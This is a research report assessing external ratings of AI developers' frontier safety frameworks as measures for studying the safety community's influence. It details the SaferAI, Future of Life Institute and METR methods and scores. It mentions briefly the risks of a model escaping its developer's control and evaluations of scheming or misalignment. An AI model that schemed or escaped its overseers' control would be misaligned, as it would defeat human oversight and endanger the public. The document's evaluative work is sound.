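# External ratings of frontier AI safety frameworks as outcome measures for influence studies

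## What is being rated, and why an influence study would use the ratings

Several groups outside the AI industry publish ratings or comparisons of how AI developers manage catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a large cyberattack, or escaping its developer's control. Four of the best-known are SaferAI's risk management ratings, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, the website AI Lab Watch, and METR's analysis of the elements that published safety policies share. SaferAI, the Future of Life Institute and METR are nonprofits, and a single researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman, makes AI Lab Watch. Unlike the other three, METR's analysis gives no scores, but readers can still use it to compare companies.

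All four have some connection to the safety community, meaning the researchers, nonprofits and funders organised around reducing catastrophic risk from advanced AI. That community wants developers to act differently, and an influence study could use the existing ratings to check whether they have. Whether the ratings can show this depends on what they assess, and much of what they assess is one kind of document, the safety framework.

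### Frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks from its most capable models. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

Typically, the developer picks a capability that would be dangerous, says how it will check whether a model has it, and promises particular protections if it does. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces OpenAI's version for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, and the "Critical" threshold if it could, among other things, enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A model past the High threshold needs safeguards before OpenAI releases it,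 while one past the Critical threshold needs them during development, even if no release is planned.

The developer runs a dangerous capability evaluation, which tests whether the model could help cause severe harm, to find out which side of a threshold the model falls on. A model may fail a task because it can't do it, or because the testers didn't give it the right tools or enough attempts. Many frameworks therefore include a commitment to proper elicitation, which means trying to bring out everything the model can do during a test. Some of the protections guard the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. Others limit what users can get out of the model, for example through filters or monitoring. Most frameworks also include conditions under which the developer would stop a release, or stop development altogether.

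METR looked for nine such elements in twelve frameworks. All twelve include protections at deployment, some form of accountability and a process for updating the policy, and eleven cover the security of the weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine say when or how often the developer will run evaluations, and nine give conditions for halting deployment. Eight give conditions for halting development. Only seven state an intention to elicit a model's full capabilities. This element bears most directly on the quality of testing, but its presence or absence doesn't establish how well a developer tests.

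The frameworks also differ in subject. Most concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and, in many cases, the automation of AI research. Cohere's covers malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. If a rater marks Cohere's framework against a list of catastrophic risks, a low mark may partly reflect this difference in subject.

### The Seoul commitments and who has published

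METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and Anthropic published the first version of its own that September. The idea spread more widely in 2024. On 21 May, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul, the UK Government announced that it and South Korea had secured safety commitments from 16 AI companies, including some from China and the Middle East. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK Government, 2024) is the official record, and its list of signatories later grew to 20.

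Under the voluntary commitments, each company agreed to publish a safety framework. Companies are asked to set out thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" (quoted in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, 2026). They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not sufficiently mitigate its risks.

By December 2025 twelve companies had published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The remaining two signatories, IBM and Samsung, are partial cases. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices but had not published a framework for severe risks, and Samsung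 had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

Little had changed by mid-2026 among the companies that had been checked recently. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to 3 June, covers nine developers. Five of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have a published framework, and all five were already among the twelve counted in late 2025. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) signed at Seoul but still had not published one. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud never signed. The Index does not cover the other signatories that lacked a framework in late 2025, so twelve is the last full count, and another company may have published one since.

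Any update to that number should count companies rather than documents, because one company can publish more than one. Laws in California and the European Union now call for frameworks too, and Anthropic publishes a Frontier Compliance Framework for California's law separately from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The Responsible Scaling Policy also keeps changing. METR's December 2025 analysis used version 2.2, and its current index lists version 3.4.

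### Influence studies

An influence study asks whether the safety community changed how developers act, often by comparing developers with strong and weak ties to it. A tie might be a founder who came out of the community, an early investment from one of its funders, or a working relationship, such as letting one of its nonprofits test models before release. A developer can have one kind of tie without the others, so a study has to say which kind it means, preferably before anyone looks at the ratings.

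The study also needs an outcome measure, the quantity it tries to explain. Ideally, this would be something like the number and quality of dangerous capability evaluations each developer ran, and how often a bad result delayed a release. Most of that information is internal to the companies, so ratings are the obvious substitute. The researcher sorts developers into two groups by their ties, compares the groups' ratings, and interprets a difference as a sign of influence.

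One reason to use the ratings in an influence study is that they are public, sometimes down to the score on each criterion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI's assessment of the twelve published frameworks, applies 65 criteria to each company. It gives the score, supporting quotes and reasoning for all 780 pairs of company and criterion, so a researcher who doubts a score can check it.

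The ratings are also numbers, or letters that convert into numbers, so they can be used in a ranking or a regression. They put every company on one scale, which the frameworks do not. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* describes companies setting their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, so one company's "High" may not match another's. To make the companies comparable, the rater has to decide what counts as equivalent.

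The ratings have also been repeated. The Future of Life Institute has published four editions of its Index, in November 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. SaferAI has also rated companies more than once, although its earlier system, announced in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, used a scale out of 5, while the 2025 assessment uses percentages. Repeated ratings might allow a before-and-after comparison, for example around the date when a company hired a safety lead from the community. Stelling and colleagues list tracking over time as a benefit of numerical scores.

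People already read the ratings as news about companies' conduct. When the latest Index came out, Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the companies' grades and changes in rank in a story about weakening commitments. An influence study would also use the ratings as information about conduct, but with more statistical analysis.

The raters had purposes other than measuring who influenced whom. Stelling and colleagues say that public assessment can show that a commitment is feasible because a competitor has already made it, put reputational pressure on companies, point each company to its own gaps, and inform regulators, investors and campaigners. Using the ratings to study influence therefore raises the issue of construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what it is used to measure. Validity depends on the use, so a score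 that is excellent for showing a regulator exactly which clauses a document lacks could still be poor evidence of what the company's testers did.

### The four instruments

The table lists the four instruments. The dates for SaferAI's latest update and for AI Lab Watch come from the Future of Life Institute, which tracks both as related work.

| Instrument | Who makes it | Evidence it reads | Companies covered | Form of the result | Latest edition |
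|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management ratings | SaferAI | Published frontier safety frameworks | The twelve with a published framework, in the 2025 assessment | Percentages | Update of July 2026, after the 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues |
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | Public documents, benchmark results, news reports and a company survey | Nine developers from the US, China and Europe | Letter grades with numerical equivalents | Summer 2026 |
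| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | Public information about what developers do | Leading developers, but not every company in the Index | Numerical scores | September 2025 |
| Common Elements | METR | Published frontier safety frameworks | The twelve with a published framework | A record of which elements each framework contains, with excerpts and no score | December 2025 |

The coverage column matters because an instrument that rates only published frameworks leaves out companies without one, such as DeepSeek and Mistral. Publishing a framework could itself be an effect of the safety community's work. If so, a study that uses such an instrument excludes the companies the community influenced least and measures its influence only among the rest.

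### Testing, documents and the raters' own position

A rating's suitability as the outcome measure depends partly on whether its scores reflect substantive testing or documentary form. Substantive testing means the evaluations a developer carried out, their quality, and their effect on decisions. Documentary form means what the developer's published documents say, regardless of what it does in practice.

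Two developers could run the same biological weapons tests with the same care, and both hold back a model when the results look bad, yet publish very different policies. One policy might be long, with named thresholds and a named person in charge, while the other is two vague pages. Raters scoring the documents would be right to put them far apart. The scores would be misused only if someone cited them as evidence that the first company tests more.

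When the Seoul commitments came out, Stein-Perlman praised them in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit* but complained that people paid almost no attention to what the existing policies said or whether companies were following them. He thought the discussion stopped at which companies had a safety plan. Ratings have improved on this, since somebody now reads the policies line by line, but it is harder to establish whether companies follow them. The 2026 Index reports how far companies have put their frameworks into practice and lists Anthropic's as substantially implemented, but the source for that is Anthropic's own answer to the survey. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot independently verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

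A score based on documents can still be useful to an influence study. If the safety community's main achievement was to get companies to write down and publish their plans, a rating of those documents would be a fair way to detect it. Researchers would have to state the finding as one about documents.

The other question is whether raters from the safety community score developers close to it differently for the same practice. Rater bias here means a gap in score, caused by the rater or the criteria, between developers whose safety practice is the same. It can arise without favouritism. For example, the criteria might ask for capability thresholds and conditions for a pause because the community developed those tools. A company that controls the same risks in another way would then lose points, while a company that hired from the community would know what to write. Raters could also score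 companies close to the community lower, either because they expect more of the companies they know best or because they know more about their failings.

A bit of arithmetic shows why both questions matter to a comparison. Leaving chance aside, and supposing that the parts simply add up, the gap in ratings between developers with strong ties and developers with weak ties is

gap in ratings = gap in testing + gap in documents + gap from the raters

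If the strongly tied group scores 15 points higher, that gap could be made up in several ways. With invented numbers, it could be 12 + 2 + 1, where the groups really do test differently, or 1 + 8 + 6, where they hardly differ in testing. It could also be 18 + 2 − 5, where raters are harder on the companies they know and the rating understates the difference in testing. The researcher would see the same 15-point gap in all three cases.

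## SaferAI's ratings: scoring what a framework commits a company to

SaferAI's ratings are the easiest of the four instruments to interpret because each is based on a single document, the company's published framework. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks alone, whereas SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, also drew on research papers and model cards (documents in which developers describe a new model and the tests they ran on it).

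Under this restriction, SaferAI gives a company credit for a practice only if its framework commits the company to it. In 2022, for example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming, in which testers probe a model for harms that nobody has listed in advance. Outsiders can't tell from an old paper whether a company still does this, so the description alone doesn't earn credit. Similarly, a developer could thoroughly test a model for biological weapons risks, describe the test in a model card, and gain nothing in the ratings.

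### Sixty-five criteria in four dimensions

The criteria come from a risk management scheme that Siméon Campos and colleagues published in 2025. Campos also co-wrote the assessment, so SaferAI is largely rating companies against its own account of good practice. However, that account adapts methods that aviation, nuclear power and finance have used for decades.

The 65 criteria fall into four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the overall score. Within a dimension, SaferAI gives more weight to the criteria it considers more important, and it publishes the weights.

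Risk identification means finding out what could go wrong. A company should classify the risks that researchers already know about, look for new ones, and work out the steps by which each could lead to harm. SaferAI calls this last task risk modelling.

Risk analysis and evaluation begins with a risk tolerance, which is the most risk the company will accept. The company can't measure a model's risk directly, so it also needs measurable proxies. A key risk indicator is a proxy for how dangerous the model is, such as its score on a hacking test. A key control indicator is a proxy for how well the protections work, such as the share of attempts to trick the model past its safeguards that succeed. The two form an if-then rule. For example, if the model scores above some level on the hacking test, no more than 1% of those attempts may succeed. The company should explain why following the rule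 would keep the remaining risk below its tolerance. It should also commit to pausing if it can't make the protections good enough.

The risk treatment dimension covers protections, including security for the model's weights, safeguards against misuse, and what SaferAI calls assurance processes, which are meant to give positive evidence that a model is safe when the other protections might not be enough. It also covers commitments about dangerous capability evaluations, including how often the company will test and how hard it will try to elicit a model's full abilities.

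Risk governance covers who makes decisions, who can challenge them and who checks that the company follows its own rules. SaferAI looks for things like a risk officer, audits, board oversight and a safe way for staff to report violations.

### From a checklist to a score

Each criterion has a checklist, and each company gets one of seven marks on it:

- 0%: the framework does not mention the subject.
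- 10%: it barely acknowledges the subject.
- 25%: it covers the subject partially, with few details.
- 50%: it has a structured approach with important gaps.
- 75%: it has substantial detail and only minor gaps.
- 90%: its coverage is comprehensive.
- 100%: it meets the highest possible standard.

The marks are closer together at the ends of the scale because SaferAI wants to distinguish precisely between a framework that omits a topic and one that only mentions it.

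One of the checklist's criteria is that the framework clearly states, at least in words, the maximum level of each covered risk that the company will accept (its risk tolerance). The company could express this as economic damage for cyberattacks and as a number of deaths for biological weapons, or it could describe a scenario.

Meta got 75%, the highest mark, because it lists catastrophic outcomes that it must prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50% because it gives numbers for misuse (more than a hundred deaths, or over a billion dollars of damage) but has no tolerance for losing control of a model. Google DeepMind got 10% because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining those terms and explicitly declines to set a tolerance for misaligned models.

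Meta's 75% is then averaged with other scores at several levels. A neighbouring criterion covers whether the tolerance combines the severity of a harm with its probability, and Meta got 10% there for saying that it hopes to see risks quantified. OpenAI also got 10%. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept. Nearly every company got 0% on the criteria for how it arrived at its tolerance. Meta's combined score for setting a risk tolerance is therefore 22%, still the best of the twelve. It did somewhat better on the rest of risk analysis and evaluation, which brings its score for that dimension to 27%. Averaging in the other three dimensions gives an overall score of 21%.

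SaferAI also gives less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will", because "may" leaves largely open what the company will do. The reasoning is that a framework should settle this before a danger appears, so that regulators, the public and the company's own staff can examine the plan.

On some criteria, SaferAI scores a company on the better of two approaches, so one that has outsiders run rigorous evaluations can get full marks without describing rigorous evaluations of its own.

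Companies can also get the same mark for different commitments. Four share the top mark of 50% for their policies on halting development when protections fall short. OpenAI promises to halt at its Critical threshold, but its policy doesn't cover withdrawing a model already in use. Anthropic commits to pausing the training of more capable models but uses weaker language about deployment. Meta commits to stopping, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" one of its catastrophic scenarios. xAI writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system", wording that Stelling and colleagues call heavily hedged. A regression that used only the marks would treat the four policies as equally firm, so a researcher studying pause commitments should read the published reasoning.

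### The scores in the 2025 assessment

The table shows the scores that Stelling and colleagues report, with the four dimensions in the order above.

| Company | Identification | Analysis and evaluation | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
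| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |
| Median | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |

These scores come from the 2025 assessment, not the July 2026 update, and apply to particular versions of the frameworks. Anthropic's score, for instance, is for the May 2025 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company released version 3 in February 2026, after the assessment closed. The table is therefore unsuitable for a study of the companies' present commitments.

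All the scores would be very low for an exam, but SaferAI deliberately chose an ambitious benchmark and expected a young industry to fall well short of what nuclear power and aviation developed over decades. Anthropic's score of 34% means that its framework contains, after weighting, about a third of what SaferAI would like to see. The score doesn't measure how much of the necessary safety work Anthropic does.

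The scale's wording makes that second reading easy. Its descriptions of the higher marks refer to "implementation", and it describes 100% as exemplary, even though the raters looked only at a policy document. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (July 2025) correctly explained that SaferAI had reviewed frameworks, but it described 100% as meaning that a company had implemented its protections in an exemplary way, and its headline was about practices. A researcher who uses the scores as an outcome measure could easily make the same mistake.

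The dimension scores are more informative than the totals because frameworks with the same total can have different strengths. xAI and NVIDIA both score 16% overall, but NVIDIA is strongest on governance, while xAI is above the median for identification and for analysis. xAI does well there partly because it sets out five concrete steps by which someone might use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon. No other company had published a risk model like that in its framework. xAI also has the lowest score of any company for treatment, at 5%. On security, it says only that it has "implemented appropriate information security standards", which SaferAI scored at 0%.

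The order at the top also depends on governance making up a quarter of the score. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one point overall because it is 14 points ahead on governance and three on treatment, while OpenAI is ahead on the other two dimensions. If governance is dropped and the other three dimensions are averaged, OpenAI comes first with about 33% and Anthropic second with 29%. G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write, falls from third place to fifth. Equal weights are reasonable, but the evidence doesn't require them, and an influence study should report whether its result holds under different weights.

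Some commitments are missing from nearly every framework. No company scored above 10% on committing to look for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. The median score for measures against losing control of a model is 6%. All twelve companies scored 0% on committing not to interfere with what outside evaluators report. A criterion on which every company scores the same can't help a study explain why companies differ, however important its subject is.

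Rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model are much more common. Ten companies scored at least 50% on them, and six of those (Anthropic, OpenAI, G42, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) scored 75%.

Meta ranks just above Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings, while AI Lab Watch and the Future of Life Institute's Index both put Google DeepMind ahead. These orderings can both be right because the ratings use different evidence to measure different things. Stelling and colleagues explain that the other two give credit for things like safety research and model cards, while theirs considers only the commitments in the framework. Meta makes more explicit commitments about risk modelling and about monitoring models after release, and Google DeepMind relies more on phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

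### The peer ceiling

None of the twelve companies scores above 34%, but a company that copied the best-scoring framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. SaferAI calls this score, which it calculates using its usual weights, the peer ceiling.

| Dimension | Peer ceiling | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 75% | 20% |
| Treatment | 54% | 21% |
| Identification | 47% | 16% |
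| Analysis and evaluation | 39% | 17% |

The gap is largest for governance. Banks and nuclear plants have long had risk committees and internal auditors, so companies could adopt these too. G42 already has a formal risk committee, for which it scored 90%, while most of the others scored zero. The ceiling for analysis and evaluation is much lower. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the methods may not exist yet, so there may be no good way of calculating a frontier model's risk for companies to adopt.

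Companies outside the group that SaferAI calls the frontier five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) have the highest score on 16 of the 65 criteria. Amazon leads on security measures, and NVIDIA leads on risk culture, for plans that include regular safety drills. Cohere, which is last overall, leads on one criterion, with 75% for how it prioritises the most severe and likely risks.

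One explanation is that the frontier developers have something to learn from the others. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that companies further from the frontier face less pressure to carry out what they write, so they risk less by writing an ambitious document. The second explanation would be a problem for an influence study that compares frontier developers with the rest, because one company might write a strong clause out of concern about safety and another because it is unlikely ever to have to act on it.

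The peer ceiling also has a statistical weakness. It takes the highest of twelve marks 65 times, and the highest mark is more likely than the others to reflect generous rating. Errors that would roughly cancel in an average therefore push the ceiling up. The ceiling is still good evidence that companies could write stronger frameworks, but 54% is probably a little too high, even as a description of the best published clauses.

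### Three limits that SaferAI states

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's documents may not match its practice. A company with strong internal procedures and a thin framework will score too low, and one that writes detailed promises and then ignores them will score too high. They cite xAI as an example of the second case, because it released Grok 4 without a model card although it had committed to sharing evaluation results. They add that public ratings could encourage companies to make promises for the sake of their reputation.

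They still think a low score is informative. The criteria cover things they believe a company should put in writing, so a low-scoring framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. That is a sensible defence if the purpose is accountability, because the public can't hold a company to a procedure that hasn't been made public. It doesn't help much in an influence study, where adopting an unpublished procedure would count as a change in behaviour just as much as adopting a published one.

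The ratings are also limited because their criteria measure whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is. A company could get a good mark for defining capability thresholds even if it set them so high that a dangerous model would not reach them. It could also promise outside audits and then hire auditors who lack the expertise or independence to find problems.

The raters also respond to how well a company writes about a process. OpenAI got 90% for its account of elicitation partly because it showed nuance and expertise, while Anthropic and Microsoft got 75% for shorter lists of methods. The raters can't see whether the process works. The marks therefore depend partly on how knowledgeable a document seems, which gives a company whose staff write well about evaluations an advantage before it has tested anything.

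The last limit is that scoring takes judgment. Reasonable people could disagree about whether a vague paragraph deserves 25% or 50%, especially when the company's terms don't fit the checklist.

### How reliable the marks are

The usual way to find out how much judgment matters is to have two people score the same material separately and calculate an inter-rater statistic, which measures how often they agree, corrected for chance agreement. Stelling and colleagues do not publish one, and their method would have made it difficult to calculate.

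One researcher gave the initial marks for identification, analysis and treatment, and another gave them for governance. Two more then reviewed all the marks for sound reasoning and for consistency between companies, and the team continued until few disagreements remained. This process is good at catching mistakes, but the reviewers started from somebody else's mark and reasoning, which tends to make people agree. Their final agreement therefore doesn't show that four people working alone would have given similar scores.

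Within each dimension, one person gave all twelve companies their initial scores, but governance had a different initial scorer. This makes comparisons between dimensions a little less reliable than comparisons between companies. For example, some of the difference between Microsoft's 25% for governance and 13% for analysis could come from one scorer being more lenient.

Small gaps between companies' overall scores can depend on just two or three marks. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising one mark from 25% to 50% would add about 0.4 points to a company's total. Three such changes would erase Anthropic's lead over OpenAI, and two would bring Google DeepMind level with Meta. Erasing Anthropic's 16-point lead over the median company would take about forty changes, all in the same direction. These numbers are approximate because the real weights are unequal. Still, a study can safely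 treat Anthropic and OpenAI as having much more extensive frameworks than Naver or Cohere, and it should treat neighbours in the table as tied.

Bias towards particular companies would be worse than random disagreement between raters. If raters read one company's ambiguous sentences more charitably than another's, the errors would add up across dozens of criteria, and reviewers from the same organisation might share the bias. Being strict with every company would matter less, because all the scores would fall and the order would hardly change.

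The published figures are also inconsistent in a few places. The peer ceiling for analysis and evaluation is 39% in the summary table, 30% in the text on that dimension and 28% in the dimension's own table. Only 39% is compatible with the overall ceiling of 54%, since 28% would lower it to 51%. The text on that dimension also gives Meta the top score, at 30%, while the tables list OpenAI at 28% and Meta at 27%. Amazon's score for having a risk committee is 10% in one place and 0% in another. These discrepancies don't change the general picture. The summary table is the better source for researchers because it is internally consistent, with each of the twelve companies' overall scores equal to the average of its four dimension scores, allowing for rounding.

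The strongest reason to trust the ratings is that SaferAI publishes its reasoning and suggestions, which run to more than 100,000 words. SaferAI didn't measure agreement between raters, but a sceptical researcher could do so by asking two people who haven't seen its marks to rate a sample of the frameworks with the company names removed. The raters should work from the full frameworks, not only the published quotations, because choosing which passages count as evidence is part of the judgment.

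## The AI Safety Index: grading companies by expert panel

The Future of Life Institute collects the evidence for the AI Safety Index, and a panel of outside experts grades the companies. The Summer 2026 edition has 37 indicators in six domains. The Index covers tests, benchmark results, incidents and lobbying as well as companies' frameworks. A company that tests its models carefully but promises little in its framework will do badly in SaferAI's ratings but may do better in the Index.

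| Domain | Indicators | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests that companies carried out on their current flagship models |
| Current Harms | 9 | Benchmark results, safeguards in use, privacy, incidents and military work |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The published framework |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities |
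| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and the treatment of whistleblowers |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Openness about models and risks, voluntary commitments, and positions on regulation |

### How the panel arrives at a grade

The Institute's staff prepare a grading sheet for each domain. For every indicator, the sheet gives a definition, the reason it matters and an entry on each company. Most entries come from the companies' own publications, such as model cards and research papers. The staff also use benchmark results, news reports and other organisations' work, including SaferAI's evidence on frameworks and AI Lab Watch's list of safety research. Summaries of Chinese, European and US state rules help reviewers compare companies that operate under different laws.

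On 20 April 2026, the Institute emailed the companies a survey to fill gaps in the public record. The Institute's description of its method lists 35 questions, but the survey's introduction and section headings both give 34. Sixteen questions are about whistleblowing, six about external testing before release, three about models in use inside the company, and nine about safety teams, frameworks and emergency plans. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the survey, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

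Companies could skip any question, and the Institute asked them to leave out confidential information because it planned to publish the answers. The survey can therefore reveal practices that a company hadn't bothered to describe, but probably not those it wants to keep secret. Answering can also raise a company's grade directly, since participation is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators.

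Evidence collection closed on 3 June, and the sheets went to seven reviewers the same day. The reviewers are volunteers, according to the Institute's two-page summary, and most are professors who work on machine learning or AI governance. Each graded only the domains that matched their expertise and gave each company one letter grade per domain. The Institute set no weights for the indicators, so one reviewer could treat external testing as essential while another barely considered it.

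Each sheet also has a short description of what the main letter grades mean. The grades are meant to be absolute, so in principle every company could get an A. For Risk Assessment, a B requires robust assessments with good elicitation and also requires that serious harms be "well-controlled". A company might run excellent tests but fail to fix a serious problem they reveal, and the scale includes no guidance on how to grade that company.

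The Institute then converts the letter grades into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. It averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

Each domain therefore counts for a sixth of the total, however many indicators it has. If a reviewer weighted all the indicators in a domain equally, each Safety Frameworks indicator would make up about 4.2% of the overall score and each Information Sharing indicator about 1.7%. The three indicators on whistleblowing would together make up 12.5%, and the three on a company's internal testing for dangerous capabilities 8.3%, so the overall score would mostly measure things other than testing.

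### The grades

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | D+ | 1.32 |
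| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | F | 0.33 |

OpenAI has an overall C in the report's table but a C+ in the accompanying text. The C is probably the intended grade, since it also appears in the Institute's two-page summary and Axios reported it. Every overall letter grade in the table also matches its score rounded down, and OpenAI's 2.28 is below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

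If the Institute rounded scores to the nearest letter grade, six of the nine companies would get a higher grade. Anthropic would have a B-, and xAI and DeepSeek would each have a D-. The Institute lists three failing companies among its key findings, but only Mistral would still fail. The numerical scores avoid this problem, so a study should use them instead of the letters.

The Institute publishes numerical scores only for the overall result, and converting the domain letter grades back into numbers doesn't recover the domain scores. Anthropic's six letters average 2.55, compared with its published score of 2.66. Alibaba Cloud's letters average more than Z.ai's, although Z.ai has the higher score. Mistral's five Fs and a D- would average 0.12 if each F were a zero, so its score of 0.33 means at least one reviewer gave it a passing grade in a domain where its published grade is F.

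The missing decimals matter most in Risk Assessment, the domain closest to substantive testing. The Institute says OpenAI now leads this domain, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all have a C+. If the Institute rounds domain scores down too, a C+ covers everything from 2.3 to just under 2.7, so OpenAI's lead could be anywhere from 0.01 to almost 0.4 points. A study of these three companies would therefore have no differences in published Risk Assessment grades to explain.

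### What an outsider cannot check

SaferAI publishes a mark and a reason for every company on every criterion, whereas the Index's reviewers grade only whole domains. The Institute publishes the evidence sheets, 54 domain grades and some quotations from reviewers, but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. Confidentiality may make reviewers more candid, especially if they might later want access to a company's models, but it also prevents outsiders from working out how much each indicator counted.

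Outsiders can't measure agreement between reviewers either. A domain score of 2.0 could come from four reviewers who all gave a C, or from two who gave an A and two who gave an F. Unanimous grades would suggest that the evidence clearly supports one grade, while split grades would suggest that the grade depends on the reviewer.

The reviewers disagreed on at least one area, governance. Some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that none of these companies had any reported whistleblowing or retaliation incidents. Given the same lack of information, a reviewer who gave credit for a clean record would grade a company differently from one who wanted evidence of good practice.

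The influence of a single reviewer is also unknown, partly because the Institute doesn't publish how many reviewers graded each domain. If one reviewer consistently graded a company a full letter higher than a colleague would have, the company's overall score would rise by 0.14 with seven reviewers in every domain and by 0.33 with three. The larger increase is more than the 0.27 separating OpenAI from Google DeepMind. Publishing the number of reviewers per domain and the range of grades would resolve much of this uncertainty without revealing who gave which grade.

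The evidence is public, so outsiders can at least find errors in it. The sheet on incidents attributes detailed survey answers about emergency response to Alibaba Cloud, which did not answer the survey. These answers match Z.ai's almost word for word. In the published survey responses, OpenAI's column has an answer about changes made to a model after its final safety tests, but the answer refers to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google DeepMind model. The Risk Assessment sheet has the opposite answer for OpenAI, that the company released the same version it had tested.

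If the reviewers saw these entries as printed, they graded some companies partly on other companies' evidence. They may have noticed the mistake, since the Institute credits Z.ai elsewhere with good incident response. But Z.ai's and Alibaba Cloud's overall scores differ by only 0.01, and without the individual grades, readers can't tell whether the mistake affected which company ranked higher.

### Risk Assessment: tests that companies report

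The Institute says this domain is about "implemented assessments, not stated commitments". Most of the evidence comes from what companies disclose about their tests in model cards and survey answers. Three of its six indicators cover internal work: dangerous capability evaluations, elicitation, and human uplift trials. The other three cover independent review of evaluations, external testing before release, and bug bounties.

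The sheet on dangerous capability evaluations covers five areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, scheming or misalignment, and manipulation. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have results in all five. OpenAI and Meta have none for manipulation, and xAI has none for automated AI research, which a reviewer counted among the "gaping holes" in its testing. Z.ai published a hacking benchmark score, but as a measure of ability rather than part of a risk assessment. The sheet lists no evaluations for DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

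Some entries include the decisions companies made after testing, which is close to what researchers studying influence would want to know. Anthropic had nine biology experts and two chemistry experts probe Claude Opus 4.7. The company found it hard to be confident whether the model had crossed its threshold for help with known weapons, and concluded that the model needed stronger protections. Meta found that Muse Spark met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, and released it after judging that safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate or lower. xAI reported test results for Grok 4.1 but assigned no risk level.

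Two reviewers considered OpenAI's coverage of risks the broadest, even though Anthropic and Google DeepMind have results in one more area than OpenAI. The reviewers may have been thinking of the variety of tests within each area, because OpenAI lists many tests. Another reviewer praised Anthropic's evaluations of autonomous research and scheming. One reviewer criticised the whole exercise for an "overly narrow definition of dangerous capabilities" and for not discussing how companies choose which risks to test.

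The elicitation indicator covers how clearly a company explains its elicitation methods. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all describe giving models tools, along with extra computing time or repeated attempts. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also report using versions of their models that don't refuse harmful requests, since a refusal can hide an ability. Some of Google DeepMind's evidence comes from a report on Gemini 3 Pro, the predecessor of the model under review. xAI mentions removing safeguards but little else, and the other four companies disclose nothing.

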